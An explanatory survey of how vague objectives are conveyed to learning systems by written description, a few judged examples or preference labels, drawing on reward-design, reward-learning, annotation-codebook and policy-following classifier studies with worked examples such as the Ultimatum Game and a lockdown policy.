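# Conveying a vague objective by description, by a few examples or by preference labels

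## What has to be conveyed, and the three ways to convey it

A vague objective is a goal that a person can apply to cases but cannot state as an exact rule or formula. Most people could recognise a "versatile" negotiator or a hostile comment, but few could write down the test they were using. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a number (the reward), and shifts its behaviour towards whatever received a higher reward. Vague objectives are a practical difficulty for this method because somebody has to supply the reward.

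The Ultimatum Game, a standard experiment in economics, is a convenient small example. A Proposer offers to split a sum of money with a Responder. If the Responder accepts, each takes the proposed share. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

Suppose a player wants an agent to play as the Responder and reject unfair offers for her. The agent can't just maximise her money, because it would then accept any positive offer. She is sure that $1 out of $10 is unfair and that $5 is fair, but she is unsure about $3.20. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the game because a user may find it hard to name an exact cut-off, such as 32.4 per cent, and easier to give examples of splits that would satisfy her. Her cut-off may not be a percentage at all. The paper's simulated users might all describe the offers they refuse as "unfair", but they apply different rules. Some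 refuse anything under 30 per cent of the sum, others refuse anything under 60 per cent, some set the cut-off at $10 or $100, and one refuses everything except an equal split.

### The same wish in three forms

The form in which the player supplies her objective is the channel. She can use a description, a statement in ordinary language with no judged cases: "Turn down offers that are insultingly low." Or she can judge a few cases and leave the rule unstated:

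| Offer to the Responder | What the agent did | Was that right? |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 out of $10 | rejected | yes |
| $2 out of $10 | accepted | no |
| $5 out of $10 | rejected | no |

Such cases are called few-shot examples when they appear in a language model's prompt. She may add an explanation to any of them, which is a short reason such as "no, because half is fair".

Preference labels are judgements collected in quantity to train a model. Here she might look at fifty offers, from ten cents to $5 in ten-cent steps, and say whether the agent should have rejected each one. If her cutoff falls in that range and she never contradicts herself, the labels locate it to within ten cents. But they don't show whether she thinks in dollars or percentages, because every offer came out of the same $10. This problem is called underdetermination, which means that several objectives fit everything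 the person has supplied. It can affect all three channels, and collecting more labels of the same sort doesn't remove it.

A preference label can be an approval label (a yes or no on one case) or a pairwise comparison (a judgement of which of two cases is better). Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, fit a scoring model to ratings and comparisons in different ways. For ratings, of which a yes or no is the simplest kind, training reduces the squared difference between the model's score and the person's rating. A comparison includes no rating, so training instead raises the probability that the model assigns to the person's choice, which the Bradley–Terry formula calculates from the difference between the two cases' scores.

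Comparisons therefore determine the differences between scores but not their overall level. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) rescales the scores to an average of zero. The player's label "rejecting $1 was better than rejecting $3" thus doesn't show whether rejecting $3 was acceptable. She can settle that by comparing rejecting the $3 with accepting it.

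The main argument for comparisons is that they suit the person giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues found them easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people preferred. Approval labels may also be implicit comparisons. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a machine based on how it did relative to their expectations, and therefore interpret a "no" as a preference for the behaviour the person expected, which the learner may never have seen. A player who initially expects little of an agent could approve of a clumsy rejection in the first week, but object to the same one in the third because they have come to expect better.

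### From a prompt to a reward

A description or a few examples can go into a language model's prompt, and the model's answer can then serve as the reward. This provides a prompted reward without training the language model on the objective. Kwon and colleagues used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, in this way and built each prompt from four parts.

1. The task: a few sentences with the rules of the game.
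2. The user's objective, as examples or as a description.
3. The episode: a hand-written routine turns what the agent has just done into text, for instance that the Proposer kept $9.21, offered $0.79, and met with a rejection.
4. The question whether this behaviour satisfies the objective.

A second routine searches the model's answer for "Yes" or "No" and converts it to 1 or 0. In the rare case where it finds neither, the researchers skip the episode. Otherwise the agent takes the number as its reward, adjusts, and plays again, and the new outcome replaces the old one in the prompt. The user writes her part once, before training begins. (For the Ultimatum Game the researchers economized: they put fifty proposals to GPT-3 in a batch and reused the stored answers as rewards.)

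Each of their examples consists of a proposed split, the Responder's action and a yes or no. The prompt never states the user's cut-off, but in the sample prompts for this game, a sentence before each question defines a desirable outcome as one in which the second player punishes the first player's selfish behaviour. The few-shot prompt therefore contains a short description as well as examples, so its results can't be attributed to the examples alone.

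The reward is also coarse. Rejecting an offer of one cent and rejecting an offer just below the threshold both earn a 1, so the reward doesn't show the agent which offers are close to the threshold. Kwon and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method and suggest using the probabilities that the language model assigns to each word as a graded score.

### From labels to a reward

The player could in principle judge every round herself, but according to Christiano and colleagues, agents can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and human feedback on all of it would be prohibitively expensive. A reward model, which is trained on preference labels to score behaviour, does most of the judging instead.

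The procedure has three steps. First, the agent acts, and a person judges a sample of what it did. Supervised learning then adjusts the reward model until its scores match those judgements as closely as possible. Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn high scores from the reward model, on any number of episodes that no person looks at. In the Ultimatum Game, fifty labelled offers could train a small reward model, which could then score ten thousand rounds of play.

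Christiano and colleagues keep collecting people's judgments of the agent's newest behaviour, and keep updating the reward model from them, while the agent trains. They report that this keeps the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Their labellers watched two clips of one or two seconds each and could choose one, declare a tie, or decline to compare them. The researchers discarded the pairs that labellers declined to compare. The method is meant for behaviour that people can recognize but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot.

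Here too a description came first, with the contractors reading one or two sentences about the task before they compared anything. But only the contractors saw this description, and the reward model learned only from their choices. In the Ultimatum Game, by contrast, the hint about selfish behaviour was in the language model's prompt.

### The channel and the learner

The player's "yes" about the 50-cent offer is the same judgement whether it appears in a prompt or as one row in a training set. An experiment that compares a few prompted examples with a large set of labels therefore tends to change both how the person supplied the objective and what sort of system learned from it. Each learner has its own prior, meaning its bias toward some objectives before the person provides any information. If the prompted examples give better results, the reason may be the learner's prior rather than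 how the person supplied the objective.

One way round this is to keep the same labels and change the learner. Kwon and colleagues trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 32 units, on the same ten judged splits that they gave GPT-3. The two did about equally well. The network fell behind only when the ten examples were replaced by one example with an explanation, and that result doesn't isolate the effect of the learner, because the network took only numbers as input and never received the explanation.

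A stricter test also keeps the model fixed and varies only how it receives the data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. They either put a training set in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on it, which means training it further so that its weights change. One training set described fictional celebrities with the name first and the description after; the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the data in the prompt, the model answered almost perfectly. After plain fine-tuning it scored near zero, because it always chose the celebrity names that had appeared as answers during training. The gap was smaller on other material. On questions about a category for which the training data held a single fact, the prompt gave hardly any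 advantage. Fine-tuning also did as well as prompting, and sometimes better, once the researchers added to the training set inferences that a language model had drawn from the data in its prompt.

Older evidence suggests a smaller difference. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared the two methods using the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples. They found that the methods generalized similarly, with large variation in both. Neither team studied a person's preferences; Lampinen and colleagues used facts and logical inferences. Their work is a reason to treat the route into the model as a separate variable, but it does not establish which route would serve the player in the Ultimatum Game better.

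The channel and the learner can also be combined in different ways. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a language model reads a written description and labels preferences in the person's place, and a reward is then fitted to those labels. The fitted rewards matched the true objective better than direct prompting did in nearly all settings, but required many more calls to the language model. The descriptions were derived from the true reward, so the test leaves out the difficulty a real user has in writing one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) combines channels. Its learner receives a short task description such as "push the cube", then comparisons, each with an optional reason, since the paper holds that the description alone cannot fully specify the reward.

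### What the prior does

Jeon and colleagues bring these kinds of evidence under one rule. Let *r* stand for a possible objective and *c* for what the person said or chose:

P(*r* | *c*) ∝ P(*c* | *r*) × P(*r*)

Belief in an objective after seeing the evidence is proportional to how well the objective fits the evidence, times the prior, which is the belief in that objective beforehand.

The rule covers every channel because the person always chooses from a set of options. In a comparison, these are the two cases she is shown, and in a description, they are the sentences she could have used. If a player asks for an agent that rejects insultingly low offers, an agent that rejects every offer technically satisfies her request. But a learner that considers her alternatives can rule out that reading, because she would have said "reject everything" if she had wanted that.

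The three judged offers in the table show how a learner's conclusion can depend on its prior. Three candidate objectives are to reject offers below 30 per cent, below $3, or below 60 per cent. The 60 per cent rule fails because it would have the agent reject $5 out of $10, which the player called wrong. The other two rules agree with all three of her judgements, so the evidence doesn't change their relative probabilities. If a learner starts with a probability of 0.6 for the 30 per cent rule, 0.3 for the $3 rule and 0.1 for the 60 per cent rule, it ends with about 0.67 for the 30 per cent rule and 0.33 for the $3 rule. If the first two starting probabilities are swapped, the final ones are too. If a Proposer then offers $10 out of $100, a learner that favours the 30 per cent rule rejects it and a learner that favours the $3 rule accepts it, although both are consistent with everything the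 player has told them.

People also make mistakes, and a learner can allow for them. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10 per cent chance that a labeller answers at random. For yes-or-no judgements, that means one answer in twenty is wrong. With that error rate, the 60 per cent rule keeps about 0.6 per cent of the belief instead of none.

Few practical systems carry out this sum. As Jeon and colleagues note, the full calculation is often intractable, and much work on reward learning looks only for the single reward that fits best. The prior is then harder to see, because it lies in which patterns the network fits most readily. Kwon and colleagues expect a language model to have "commonsense priors about human behavior" because it was trained on a huge body of text. Those priors should help a player whose sense of fairness is ordinary, but a player with an unusual one presumably needs evidence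 strong enough to outweigh them.

### Accuracy and effort

Labelling accuracy is how often the learned score agrees with the person's own judgement. Agent accuracy is how often an agent trained on that score behaves as the person wanted. Kwon and colleagues measure labelling accuracy during training and agent accuracy afterwards. In most of their experiments, a formula they wrote stands in for the person. This makes agreement easy to count, but the formula gives a definite answer even in borderline cases such as $3.20, where a person might hesitate.

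High labelling accuracy does not guarantee a good agent. While an agent still behaves badly most of the time, a scorer that always answers "no" will usually agree with the person, but the agent learns nothing because every action earns 0. An inaccurate scorer can also produce a good agent. If a game has two acceptable outcomes and the scorer recognises only one, the agent can still behave perfectly by reaching that one.

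Effort is the person's time, the number of judgements she makes, the words she writes and the mental load she reports. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) weigh human time and mental effort against how well the model's choices agree with the person's. To keep the comparison fair, they give every method five minutes of the user's time.

Effort includes both time and thought, which are hard to convert into each other. The labellers of Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds over an average comparison, so fifty comparisons at four seconds each take a little over three minutes. Writing a one-sentence description may take less time but more thought. Li and colleagues give two reasons for the extra thought: people lack perfect insight into their own preferences, and whoever writes the description has to foresee awkward cases that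 a labeller would have been shown.

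## Writing a description of the objective

The shortest description is a name. A name such as "total welfare" or "hostile" is enough if the learner already connects it with the test the writer has in mind. If the learner understands the name differently, it will apply its own meaning, so the writer has to explain more.

### When a name is enough

Kwon and colleagues tested the favourable case with four well-known two-player games: Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player has two actions, so each game has four outcomes, and every outcome gives each player a reward. They listed the four outcomes in a prompt and asked GPT-3 which ones satisfied a named objective, without including any examples that had already been judged.

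There were four objectives. Total welfare picks the outcomes with the largest sum of rewards, and equality picks those where both players get the same. Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, picks the outcomes where the worse-off player gets as much as possible. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if neither player could get more without the other getting less. In the prompt's version of Chicken they come apart like this:

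| Outcome | Rewards | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 1 and 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| C | 3 and 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| D | 0 and 0 | no | yes | no | no |

The researchers named the objective in the prompt and ended the prompt with the start of a definition, such as "Total welfare is", which GPT-3 had to complete before it picked outcomes. For comparison, they also asked GPT-3, without mentioning an objective, which options the players should select.

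Average labelling accuracy was 0.61 with the objective named and 0.19 without it. Random guessing would have scored about 0.13, because an answer that included any wrong outcome got zero. Agents trained on the labels were more accurate than the labels, averaging 0.88 with a stated objective and 0.54 without one. With a stated objective, the agents were always right for total welfare and equality and right 75 per cent of the time for the other two objectives.

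Agents can be more accurate than their labels here because an agent needs to reach only one correct outcome. In Chicken, for example, an agent that reaches A is correct even if GPT-3 fails to label B and C as Pareto-optimal too. But three of the four outcomes in Chicken maximise total welfare, so even an agent that has learned nothing and picks at random is right three times in four. Labelling accuracy is therefore a better measure of whether the name conveyed the objective.

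GPT-3 got one definition partly wrong. It described Rawlsian fairness as the least a player could get if the other player maximised their own reward. In Chicken that figure is 1, which the worse-off player gets in B and C, whereas Rawlsian fairness picks A. Kwon and colleagues also scrambled the games by attaching the same pairs of rewards to different actions. This shouldn't affect a model that applies the definitions, because the right answers depend only on the rewards, but accuracy fell for most objectives. The average gain from naming the objective shrank from 48 percentage points to 36. The researchers suspect that GPT-3's training text included the games with their usual rewards.

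Current models would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. A limit that newer models don't remove is that all four objectives have textbook formulas, so a user who wanted total welfare could have written the reward function herself in one line. The experiment shows that a name can retrieve a definition the model already holds. It doesn't test an objective whose definition is in dispute. (The researchers also tuned the prompt's wording on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four test games.)

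### When the person means something else by the word

Political scientists sort news reports into categories whose definitions are disputed, so they use a codebook, a document that defines each category and explains how to apply it. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest". One project that counts crowds in the United States includes rallies supporting a person or an issue, while another widely used scheme excludes gatherings supporting a person or policy. A language model given only the word "protest" therefore cannot match both definitions.

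A model may go on using its own definition of a category even when the prompt supplies one. Halterman and Keith tested this with two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, and a codebook on political violence in Pakistan. Accuracy fell when they shuffled the category names so that each definition had the wrong name, and also when they replaced the names with neutral codes. In one stripped-down version of the prompt, Mistral-7B scored better with the category names alone than with names and definitions together. On a different codebook, it chose the welfare category for a sentence in favour of education funding, although the entry for welfare explicitly excludes education.

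Those were weak models by present standards, but later work hasn't settled the matter. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also reassigned definitions among category names in three sets of political texts and found that models rarely followed the new definitions. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports roughly the opposite. Models generally followed the definition in the prompt when it conflicted with their own associations, though their sensitivity to the quality of a definition varied by model and task.

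A less artificial test compares definitions that someone might want to use. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev and Vergani (2026) had a model label the same texts twice, under two competing definitions of a concept. They mention hate speech, fake news and terrorism as concepts with several defensible definitions. As a control, they reworded one definition without changing what it required, since a model may change some labels just because the wording is different. They conclude that the labels depend on the definition in the prompt.

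These results may be compatible. With reassigned definitions, a model has to write "riot" where people would normally write "assassination", whereas a rival definition of hate speech only shifts the boundary of a category the model already recognises. I think the evidence suggests that definitions can often shift a category's boundary but less often replace a concept, though none of these studies tests that directly. In any case, someone drafting a description should avoid a name whose ordinary meaning conflicts with the definition.

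### What a description is worth in labels

If a description carries information, a person who writes one should need fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured this saving by fine-tuning the same language model, RoBERTa-large, in two ways on the same labelled data. One version received the bare text and learned to choose a class through a newly added output layer. The other received the text inside a fill-in-the-blank sentence. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, the sentence included an instruction to answer from the passage, and the model filled the blank with "yes" or "no".

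They trained both versions on 10 labelled cases, then 15, then 20, and so on up to the full dataset, and plotted accuracy against the number of cases. At any given accuracy, the horizontal gap between the two curves is the number of extra cases the unprompted version needs to catch up. The average data advantage is the average of this gap over the range of accuracies that both versions reach:

average advantage = area between the curves ÷ height of the shared accuracy range

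For example, suppose the prompted version needs 100 cases to reach 70 per cent and 400 to reach 80 per cent, and the unprompted version needs 300 and 900. The gap grows from 200 cases to 500. If it grows steadily, the average advantage is 350 cases.

On most of the eight tasks, the prompt's advantage was in the hundreds of cases. It was about 750 cases for the yes-or-no questions, about 280 for a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, and about 3,500 for MNLI, a much larger inference dataset. Two of the estimates had margins of error nearly as large as the estimates themselves. On a task about word senses, the prompt did harm equivalent to losing about 420 cases.

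These figures don't measure what it takes to convey a vague objective by description alone, because both versions were fine-tuned on labels and the prompt was an addition. The prompts also contained little description. When Le Scao and Rush swapped the answer words for random first names, the prompted version kept nearly all of its advantage on MNLI, which suggests that most of the benefit there came from the form of the sentence. On a dataset of only 250 cases, the same swap removed most of the advantage, so the meaning of the words seems to matter more when labels are scarce.

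They also found that the choice among sensible prompts rarely mattered more than the variation between training runs. That is reassuring for tasks where the labels already fix the right answer. But a person describing "hostile" is deciding what the right answer is, so two sensible wordings can describe different filters.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced the release of two open-weight models built to take a description of the objective as an input. They receive a written policy and a piece of content, and return a verdict with their reasoning. A traditional safety classifier instead learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy, and has to infer the policy from what the flagged examples have in common. Changing the policy then requires retraining the classifier, whereas the user of a policy-reading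 model can edit the text.

This method still uses labels, but at an earlier stage. OpenAI says it began developing the internal tool behind these models by rewarding a model for matching expert judgements on policy-labelling tasks. Experts supplied those judgements to teach the general skill of applying a policy, so someone who writes a new policy has to supply only the text.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the skill is real and incomplete. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the accompanying technical report, describes a test in which the model received several policies at once and got credit only if its verdict was right under every one. The larger model scored 46.3 per cent, against 32.5 per cent for the general model from which OpenAI made it. The scoring makes this look worse than it is: with five policies and independent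 errors, a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each would score about 47 per cent. (OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were.)

The same report says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning directly from the policy. OpenAI suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for more complex risks. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written by OpenAI and ROOST, a group that develops open-source safety tools, goes further and says that classifiers trained on thousands of examples will "likely perform better". Neither document says how large the gap is, because the published comparisons cover only reasoning models.

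Halterman and Keith report numbers for a much smaller model, Mistral-7B. With the Pakistan codebook in its prompt, it scored 0.53 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier flags the wrong cases or misses the right ones. After fine-tuning on about 21,000 labelled reports, with the codebook still in the prompt, it scored 0.82. Training had mostly stopped helping after about a tenth of the examples, so a couple of thousand might have been nearly enough. On a set of protest reports, fine-tuning raised the score only from 0.65 to 0.72.

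Training can make a model more accurate without making it better at following descriptions. Mishra and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning strengthened the link between the original names and definitions but didn't reliably make models follow changed ones. So a person who expects to revise her objective may prefer a somewhat less accurate model that responds to revisions.

Some specialised safety models are poor at following a written policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several models the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. With the policy in its prompt, Llama Guard, which is fine-tuned for a fixed list of harms, scored an F1 of 0.24 on randomly chosen posts, while the general model it was fine-tuned from scored 0.44. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that image classifiers also often recognise risky content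 but do not reliably follow a changed policy. Asking for free-form reasoning may not fix this, since *LPG* (2026) warns that models reasoning this way tend to skim the policy text and fall back on the safety priors from training.

Labelled data can come without a description of what the labels mean. RVL-CDIP sorts 400,000 scanned documents into 16 categories, but its creators published no definitions of the categories. Larson and Leach had to write criteria before they could count the labelling errors for *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026). They judged about 10.5 per cent of the labels wrong, ranging from 1.5 per cent for résumés to 31.3 per cent for letters. A classifier trained on such labels can match them almost perfectly and still not follow any criteria a person would have written down.

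### Drafting the description

In the Bluesky study, models given only the label names and their short definitions, 242 words in all, flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding each label's scope and exceptions roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. With the full policy, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's deployed system. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe by the annotators' standard, so small differences between scores mean little, but the drop in needless flagging appeared across models.

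For a filter against hostile comments, a draft could go in four steps.

1. **Name the concept.** Choose the ordinary word closest to what you object to. If the trouble is insults between users, "personal attack" is a better name than "hostile", which also covers angry comments about the weather.
2. **Define it in a sentence.** "A personal attack is a comment that insults or threatens another commenter."
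3. **State the exceptions, in both directions.** "Include insults phrased as jokes or as sarcastic praise. Exclude comments that quote an insult in order to object to it."
4. **Give the boundary.** "Harsh criticism of what someone wrote is allowed. Remarks about the writer's intelligence or character are not. If a comment contains both, treat it as a personal attack."

Halterman and Keith use much the same order in their codebook format: a label, a one-sentence definition, then clarifications of what belongs and what doesn't. Their entry for "riot" requires a violent clash between sizeable groups or a crowd that turns violent, and neither group can be a state force. Students fighting the police therefore go under "violent political demonstration". When the researchers rewrote existing codebooks in this format, Mistral-7B's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.53 on the Pakistan reports and from 0.51 to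 0.65 on the protest reports, but barely changed on a codebook with 142 categories.

The last sentence of step 4 matters because exceptions can conflict with definitions. When two models in the Bluesky study disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, one tended to cite the definition of "rude" and the other the exceptions to it. ROOST and OpenAI advise policy writers to state which rule takes precedence, avoid words like "generally" and "usually", and send ambiguous cases to a person.

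Their early testing favoured policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or about 300 to 450 words, although the model can handle about 10,000 tokens. The eleven Bluesky labels with scope and exceptions came to 1,440 words, or about 130 words each. A filter with one category probably needs no more than a page.

Both formats end with a few judged examples near the boundary. These are few-shot examples, so a prompt that includes them doesn't rely on the description alone. The description is worth testing without them first, and Mamaev and Vergani's comparison is an easy way to do it. You can label a hundred comments using the draft, a paraphrase of it, and a rival definition you would reject. If the paraphrase changes three labels and the rival changes fifteen, the model is responding to the content of the definition. If both change about the same number, either the draft and the rival agree on nearly all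 of those comments or the model is using its own notion of a personal attack. You can tell which by reading the comments on which the two definitions should differ. If the model is ignoring the definition, more rewording may not help much, but judged examples might. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, models followed reassigned definitions substantially more often when the examples in the prompt agreed with them.

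## Finding what a description leaves undecided

The word "unfair" didn't specify the Ultimatum Game player's cut-off, and other descriptions have similar gaps. Finding them requires an exact definition of underdetermination that distinguishes objectives that really differ from those that are only written differently. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) treats a reward function as a way of ranking behaviours by their total reward. Doubling every total doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change the objective. A description is underdetermined, then, if two reward functions both satisfy everything in it but rank at least one pair of behaviours in opposite order. For a filter that only answers yes or no, the description is underdetermined if two readings of it give different answers on at least one comment.

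By that standard, nearly every sentence is underdetermined. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistics research that identifies underspecification as a common feature of human language. The writer needs to know whether the disputed cases will come up and whether she cares how they are decided.

### Four things a description can omit

| What is missing | Description | Two readings that both fit |
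|---|---|---|
| A threshold | "Reject unfair offers." | Reject anything below 30 per cent, or anything below 60 per cent |
| A weight between goals | "Keep infections low without needless lockdowns." | A day of lockdown is as bad as half an infection, or as bad as a whole one |
| An exception | "Everything I touch should turn to gold." | Everything, or everything except food, water and people |
| The sense of a word | "Do not extract hashtags." | Ignore Nike if it appears as #Nike, or list Nike without the symbol |

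*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses King Midas's wish for gold as an example of a misspecified reward. Midas would presumably have excluded his daughter from the wish at once if anyone had asked about her.

The hashtag instruction comes from an experiment in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), in which people checked a language model's lists of the well-known names in tweets. One participant wanted the model to ignore Nike altogether when the tweet contained #Nike, while another wanted Nike on the list without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, code that looked for the # character. Its results matched the second participant's judgment but not the first's, however many outputs the first participant graded.

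Some of these gaps are easier to spot than others. A writer who rereads "low" or "unfair" can see that a number is missing, and two goals joined by "without" should make her wonder how much of one to give up for the other. A missing exception is harder to notice because nothing in the text points to it. An ambiguous word may be just as hard to notice, since she reads it in the sense she meant.

### Two rewards for the same sentence

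Suppose a health official asks for a policy that will "keep infections low without needless lockdowns", and a simulator predicts the results of two policies over the same season.

| Policy | Infections per 10,000 people | Days of lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 60 |
| Loose | 50 | 20 |

One programmer decides that a day of lockdown costs half as much as an infection:

- Strict: −20 − (0.5 × 60) = −50
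- Loose: −50 − (0.5 × 20) = −60

Another decides that they cost the same:

- Strict: −20 − (1 × 60) = −80
- Loose: −50 − (1 × 20) = −70

The strict policy scores higher under one formula and the loose policy under the other. Both formulas penalise infections and lockdowns, so she can't use the official's sentence to reject either. The strict policy prevents 30 infections but adds 40 days of lockdown, so it scores higher whenever the penalty for a day of lockdown is less than 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 of the penalty for an infection.

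The word "needless" doesn't settle the matter. Whether the extra 40 days are needless depends on whether avoiding 30 infections is worth them, and the official didn't say how to weigh infections against days.

### When a model writes the reward

Instead of a programmer, a language model could choose the weight. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, by Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, W. Bradley Knox and Emma Brunskill, measures how well that works. It uses the three simulated tasks of setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and steering a fleet of autonomous cars on a highway, all taken from earlier research. Each task came with two hand-written reward functions, for a total of six known objectives to recover.

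The two lockdown rewards differ in one term. Both subtract 10 times the fraction of the population in a critical condition, up to 0.1 for the severity of the current rules, and 0.02 for each level by which the rules change. One also has a penalty for tightening the rules while few people are infected. The penalty is 10 if nobody has been infected and shrinks to zero as the total of infected, critical and dead reaches 0.5 per cent of the population. The strictest lockdown lowers the reward by 0.1 per time step, so tightening once before the first infection lowers it by as much as a hundred steps at the strictest level.

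For each objective, the researchers had a language model write two descriptions. For the "privileged" description, the model saw the code of the true reward and put it into words, including the exchange rates. One lockdown description, for instance, equates an extra 1 per cent of the population in critical condition with the strictest level of restrictions. The "realistic" description is a form like one a careful official might fill in, with outcomes to aim for, outcomes to avoid, and advice on trade-offs. It advises being "very hesitant" to tighten early when infections are low, which is mild wording for a ratio of a hundred to one.

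Even the privileged descriptions have gaps. One for insulin mentions a "non-linear transformation" of blood glucose but omits the formula, which puts the lowest risk at about 139 milligrams per decilitre. One for driving mentions a minimum safe following time but doesn't specify that it is one second.

The researchers then explained the task and the simulator's variables to Gemini 3 and asked it to write a reward function in Python. They did this with the privileged description of the objective, with the realistic one, and with no description.

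#### Scoring the result

The researchers scored each reward with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues devised to compare a reward's ranking of behaviour with a person's. A trajectory is one run of behaviour from start to finish. The formula is

coefficient = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, Q is the number they rank in opposite ways, X is the number tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 if the rankings match completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties it reduces to (P − Q) ÷ (P + Q), so a coefficient of 0.5 means that they agree on three pairs out of four, and 0 means that they agree on half.

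In a driving example from the same paper, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that drives safely nine times out of ten and crashes the tenth time earns (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 4 on average, so it ranks above the parked car. If a person ranks the parked car above the one that sometimes crashes, but otherwise ranks the behaviours as the reward does, then five of the six pairs formed by the four kinds of behaviour match and one doesn't. The coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Raising the crash penalty above 90 would bring the coefficient to 1.

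The experiments with Gemini 3 used the true reward in place of the person and drew the pairs from 500 simulated runs, so the coefficient is close to labelling accuracy. The researchers didn't measure agent accuracy because training agents in these simulators takes a lot of computation.

#### What the descriptions added

For the lockdown reward with the early-tightening penalty, Gemini's functions averaged −0.08 with no description, −0.37 with the realistic description and −0.14 with the privileged one. For the insulin reward concerned with health risks, the averages were 0.16, 0.27 and 0.21. Each average covers three runs and has a standard error between 0.10 and 0.29, so the differences are hard to distinguish from noise, but there is no sign that a very detailed description helped with either objective.

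The privileged description did help with simpler aims. The coefficient rose from −0.20 without a description to 0.84 with the privileged one when the aim was to keep down the cost of insulin treatment, and from 0.67 to 1.00 when the aim was just the average speed of all the cars.

### The same text, used to judge pairs

The researchers' own method, Experience-free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), never asks the model for the weights. It has two stages.

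1. Two copies of the language model hold a structured conversation, one as the stakeholder and one as a facilitator. They settle on a few measurable features, such as the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the rules, and write code to compute each of them.
2. A program invents pairs of outcomes by picking values for those features at random. The language model reads the description and chooses the better outcome in each pair, by majority vote over three tries. An algorithm then looks for weights that reproduce the choices.

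The program asks only about pairs of outcomes whose ranking still varies among the weights that fit the answers so far. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two features, on the theory that such pairs are easier to judge. Many of the invented outcomes could never occur in the simulator. With the privileged description, the two uses of the text compare as follows.

| Objective | Model writes the reward | Model judges pairs (EARS) |
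|---|---|---|
| Lockdowns, with the early-tightening penalty | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Lockdowns, without it | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost of treatment | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Driving: speed, safe gaps and comfort | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Driving: average speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

On health risks, if ties are rare, agreement rises from about 60 per cent of pairs when the model writes the reward to 92 per cent when it judges pairs. The realistic description gave much the same result there, with 0.27 for the written reward and 0.85 for judging pairs. Judging pairs made little difference where the written reward was already good.

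The clear exception is the driving objective that combines speed, safe gaps and comfort. With the realistic description, the written reward scored 0.27 and EARS scored −0.03. The paper doesn't explain this, but the true reward has features that a reader would be unlikely to guess from the description. Safe gaps count for a tenth as much as speed and comfort. A crash earns zero, which is more than a slow and jerky moment without a crash earns. The privileged description includes the one-tenth weight, but EARS still scored only 0.20 with it.

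#### Where the loss occurs

The wording of the description probably doesn't explain the insulin result. The same model had the same description both times, so the text must have contained more of the objective than the written reward captured. Some of the objective is lost when the model turns words into numbers. To write the lockdown reward, the model has to scale 10, 0.1 and 0.02 correctly relative to one another, while judging a pair only requires deciding which outcome is worse.

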